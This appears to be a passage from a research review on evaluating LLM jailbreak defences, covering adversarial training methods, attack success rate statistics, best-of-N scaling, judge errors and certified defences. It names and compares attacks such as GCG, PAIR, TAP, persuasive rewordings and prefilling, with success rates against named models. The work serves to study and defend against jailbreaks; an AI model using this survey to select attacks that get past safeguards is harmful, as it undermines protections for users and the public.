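Even repeated tests of a released model can disagree. GCG's success rate against the released CAT model for Zephyr was 15% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 5% in *MixAT*'s. Zhang and colleagues give a single figure for each model, with no error range. *MixAT* reports that chance affects models with moderate attack success rates more than very strong or very weak models, so repeat runs of CAPO on Mistral would be especially useful.

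Their comparison may also favour reweighting slightly. They tuned WARDEN's settings on validation data separately for each model and base method, but left the base methods' own settings unchanged. Tuning the base methods as much might have narrowed the gap.

### Attacks the test left out

An earlier attempt at reweighting shows that a gain can disappear under a different attack. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a method that gives more weight to images that an attacker can push across the classifier's decision boundary in fewer steps. It reported 53.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack, compared with 46.7% for ordinary adversarial training.

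In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) then multiplied the classifier's output scores by 10 while computing the attack. This gave the attacker stronger gradients to follow without changing which answer the classifier ranked first. The reweighted model's accuracy fell to 43.9%, below the 46.7% for ordinary adversarial training. The same change made the attack weaker against the ordinary model. The reweighting had apparently made the gradients less useful to the attacker without making the model safer.

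There is no evidence that WARDEN has this fault, but it is worth checking. Most of CAT's gain on Mistral was against GCG, a gradient-based attack whose success rate fell from 32.5% to 17.5%. Zhang and colleagues tested every model with the same attack implementations and didn't report an attack designed to exploit the reweighting.

They also left out the attacks that CAT handles worst. In their test, the released CAT model for Zephyr had an average ASR of 5%. In *MixAT*'s tests, persuasive paraphrases, PAIR and TAP (a related method that explores many rewordings) each succeeded on 40% to 42.5% of requests to that model, and the best-of-all ASR was 70%. It is unknown whether reweighting helps against these attacks.

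Zhang and colleagues warn that reweighting gives no guarantee against substantially different attacks. Past-tense and translated requests would be an easy way to test this. Their experiments also don't test reweighting without an attacker, so they measure what the weights add to adversarial training but not what reweighting could achieve on its own.

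## How much do published attack success rates say about the worst case?

WARDEN lowered one Llama 3 model's average attack success rate (ASR) to zero in a test with 40 harmful requests. Other jailbreaks may still work on that model. A tester tries only some of the possible attacks, and the best of those can't beat the best of all attacks:

$$\max_{a \,\in\, \text{attacks tried}} \text{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \,\in\, \text{all attacks}} \text{ASR}(a)$$

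If the judge makes no mistakes, a measured ASR is therefore a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve on the same requests, whether the developer reweighted fixed data or trained against an attacker. But the measured rate may understate the worst case more for one approach than for the other. If the test attacks resemble one method's training data, as the diffusion prompts resembled DAT's, that method will look safer than it is.

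### What 40 requests can show

Suppose an attack would succeed on a share $p$ of all requests like those in the test. The chance that it fails on 40 requests drawn at random is $(1-p)^{40}$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

A model with no failures in 40 requests could still fail on about one in 14, based on the one-sided 95% upper bound. With no failures in 159 requests, the bound is 1.9%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. The WARDEN test ran four attacks on the same 40 requests, which produces 160 results but much less information than 160 separate requests would, because a model that withstands one attack on a request often withstands the others.

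Small samples also make it hard to tell methods apart. On Zephyr, at least one attack got past MixAT on six of 40 requests, and past MixAT with GCG on three. The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates are about 6% to 30% and 2% to 20%.

Coalson and Hong (2026) had far more data in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They trained five models to keep refusing even when several of the internal features behind refusal are disabled, and compared this method with four other defences under six attacks, mostly on 200 requests. The new method's average ASR was 1.64%, compared with 2.08% for latent adversarial training. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.89 points in favour of the new method to just past zero, so even with this much data the difference was not quite statistically significant. The interval also accounts only for the choice of requests, not for variation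 between training runs.

### One attempt and a thousand

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The calculation assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. The same average of 0.1% can hide very different models:

| How the 0.1% arises | Requests broken after 1 attempt | After 100 | After 1,000 |
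|---|---|---|---|
| Every request falls to 0.1% of attempts | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One request in ten falls to 1% of attempts, the rest never fall | 0.1% | 6.3% | 10% |
| One request in 1,000 always falls, the rest never fall | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

63% is the highest possible figure for independent attempts, because spreading the same average success rate unevenly always gives a lower figure. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can exceed that.

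Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict the result of a long attack from a short one. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. From the success rate after $n$ attempts, they then estimate the rate after $N$:

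$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means that more requests are almost immune. Suppose two models both have an ASR of 30% after 100 attempts. The estimated ASR after 1,000 attempts is 72% if $\alpha$ is 0.4 but 44% if it is 0.1. Predictions from 100 attempts missed the measured rate at 1,000 by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

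Coalson and Hong measured the effect on defended models, using an attack that sends thousands of slightly scrambled copies of each request. "Fixed refusal examples" below means training on harmful answers that switch to a refusal partway through, with no attacker involved in the training. DeepRefusal trains a model to refuse while a single internal refusal feature is disabled.

| Training | Llama 2 7B: 1,200 attempts | Llama 2 7B: 7,200 attempts | Gemma 2 2B: 1,200 attempts | Gemma 2 2B: 7,200 attempts |
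|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 91.4% | 98.0% | 73.9% | 82.0% |
| Fixed refusal examples | 40.7% | 58.0% | 7.8% | 12.0% |
| CAT | 17.3% | 22.0% | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.6% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 24.0% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 8.4% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% |

CAT's attack success rate on Llama 2 had almost levelled off by the end, but DeepRefusal's rate on Gemma rose sixfold. The order of the methods also depends on the model, as CAT did far better than fixed refusal examples on Llama 2 but far worse on Gemma. The final rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test used only 50 requests, so the smaller gaps mean little.

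The gap between average and worst case can be much larger when the attempts use different templates. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own answers. The teacher was a copy of the same model given safety instructions. They compared this method with ThinkSafe, which trains on safe answers that the model wrote beforehand. The table covers Qwen3-8B on 159 harmful behaviours.

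| Attack | ThinkSafe: attempts that succeed | ThinkSafe: behaviours broken at least once | Self-distillation: attempts that succeed | Self-distillation: behaviours broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 1.4% | 90.6% | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| Persuasive rewordings | 1.5% | 14.5% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Prefilling | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.6% | 13.8% | 12.8% | 15.7% |

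For most of the behaviours, at least one human-written jailbreak worked, even though the average ASR was only 0.7%. This could happen if a few templates work on many behaviours while a large number nearly always fail.

Papers don't always count attempts the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 tries per request and another scored 31% with one. They also sent plain harmful requests, 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B with its answers made more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, so this isn't an exact comparison.

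*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. If each of five independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, the attack success rate is 97% when one success is enough and 3% when all five must succeed. The 3% figure measures how reliable the attack is, not the worst case.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

In the self-distillation experiment, the new method did better than ThinkSafe against the three attacks that don't adapt to the model's replies and worse against PAIR, which does. A developer who ran only the first three would have reported a clear improvement. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

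The gap is also large for some recent commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The static attacks were six fixed ways of disguising a request, such as encodings and role-play templates. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

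| Attack | Learns from replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Yes | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (partial run) | Yes | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| Persuasive rewording | No | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

TAP and PAIR account for 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 92% of those on Fable 5, even though Franco made several times as many attempts with the static disguises. Safety training apparently protects these two models against those disguises. But an attack can work without adapting, since a single persuasive rewording did almost as well as TAP on Fable 5.1.

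On the two attacks used against all three models, Fable 5.1, the newest, had the highest average attack success rate (ASR), at 8.2%, compared with 2.7% for Fable 5 and 5.8% for Opus 4.8. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. Some groups of requests had much higher ASRs than these averages, such as those about psychological manipulation, where the ASR for Fable 5.1 was 45.6%.

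Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP comes from empty replies. Across the two shared attacks, Fable 5 returned a non-empty reply to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that each model answered, the success rate was 9.7% against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Not replying does stop an attack, but all the test requests were harmful, so the results don't show how empty replies would affect ordinary users.

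Failing a static test is much more informative than passing one. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A developer could have found that weakness by running a static test of old attacks.

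### Newer figures for commercial models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on requests about chemical and biological weapons. In its November 2026 results, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%. If attempts were independent and every request equally vulnerable, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51% at a rate of 1.4% and 95% at 5.7%. The real chances could be much lower if a few requests account for most of the successful attempts.

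Some testers measure the attacker's effort instead. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It put the cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. But the UK AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of its own testing, so FAR.AI's result shows only that the model resisted one team with one budget and one level of access.

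The institute also tracks how long its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but that the institute's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Time and cost show progress that recording only whether an attack succeeded would miss, though both depend on the testers' skill.

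### The judge can change the ranking

A measured ASR also includes the judge's mistakes. If $\alpha$ is now the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate for a single attempt is

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it wrongly labels harmful. In one example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge's TPR and FPR differ between the two models.

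A measured ASR can overstate the danger as well as understate it, because the judge can flag harmless answers. These false positives matter most for a model that is already fairly safe. With a true rate of 0.5%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the measured rate is 2.4%, almost five times too high. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, a request that never produces a harmful answer has a 63% chance of counting as broken after 100 attempts.

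Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, scored the same answers from seven small open models with two judges, a phrase matcher that searched for refusals and a language model that rated the content. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest attack success rate under the phrase matcher, at 40.8%, but its rate was only 18.4% under the language model judge, where Mistral 7B had the highest at 62.0%. Most of the difference for Llama 3.1 arose because the phrase matcher missed refusals written with curly apostrophes and counted 49 of them, out of 250 answers, as successful attacks.

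The content judge isn't a reliable standard either. It rated only 2.6% of answers fully harmful, and most of the attacks it counted as successful produced only partial answers. Niloy and Rahaman hadn't yet validated it against human labels, and an early check by a non-expert found far less harm than the judge did. The judge was also given only the first 500 characters of each answer, which can hide harm that comes later. When Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks, about a fifth began like a refusal or with a warning, and most of these went on to supply what the attacker had asked for.

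In Franco's tests, the ranking of two of the three models depended on how many of the five judges had to agree. When one vote was enough, Opus 4.8 had the highest ASR, 10.4% versus 9.9% for Fable 5.1. When all five had to agree, Fable 5.1 had the highest, 4.1% versus 1.4% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. Other judges could have given different results, since the strictest of the five confirmed 20% of the answers it reviewed and the most lenient 66.5%.

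### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence sets an upper limit on what an attacker can do, but only within a defined set of changes to a prompt. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly hide a random part of the user's message, ask the model each time whether to refuse, and follow the majority. An attacker who changes a few tokens can affect only the votes in which at least one of those tokens is visible.

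Suppose a message has 20 tokens, each vote shows five of them, and the attacker replaces two. The chance that a vote includes neither replaced token is

$$P = \binom{18}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5} \approx 55\%$$

The attacker can therefore change at most 45% of the votes. If 95% of the votes on the original message were for refusal, just over half will still be for refusal, so the attacker can't flip the decision. By replacing three tokens, the attacker could change 60% of the votes, which could flip even a unanimous refusal.

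In general, the majority's lead has to be larger than $2(1-P)$. Cheng and colleagues require only a lead larger than $1-2P$, which isn't enough. In this example, their condition would certify a 51% majority against an attacker who can change 45% of the votes.

Even a sound certificate of this kind covers only small edits, as with the earlier Wasserstein certificate, and many jailbreaks change nearly every token. The certificate also preserves the model's original decision even when it is wrong, so a model that would have answered the original harmful request is guaranteed to answer slightly altered versions too. Showing fewer tokens in each vote extends the guarantee to larger edits but makes the message harder to understand.

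Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is a test result that the certificate doesn't cover.

### What a fair comparison should report

A fair comparison of reweighting and attacker-in-the-loop training would start both from the same model and data, repeat each training run several times, and report the spread of results. It would also need more requests than most studies in this field have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in attack success rate from 10% to 5%, a tester needs roughly 430 requests for each model. Using the same requests for both models can reduce that number.

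An evaluation should report the number of successes for each attack and each group of requests, and the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds. It should also state how many attempts the attacker had and show how the success rate rises with more attempts, for example after 1, 100 and 1,000. Testers can start with a fixed set of attacks, which is easy to run. They should then tune attacks separately to each finished model, using the same budget for each, and include some types of attack that neither model trained on.

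Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. People should check a sample of full answers, including some that the judge labeled harmless. The judge should not have been used to supply training rewards or select training prompts.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for over-refusal. It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests, including under common attacks, with how often it answers harmless ones. A research comparison should report the two rates separately and include harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. If possible, the tester should also adjust both models to refuse the same share of harmless prompts before comparing their ASRs.

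Testing several base models matters as much as any of this. In Coalson and Hong's main experiment, training on fixed refusal examples did better than CAT, which trains against an attacker, on three of the five models. Its average ASR was still higher, at 11.1% compared with 4.5% for CAT, mainly because it lowered Gemma 2 9B's ASR only from 47.5% to 39.6%, while CAT lowered it to 6.6%. A study that used just one of these models could have favoured either approach.
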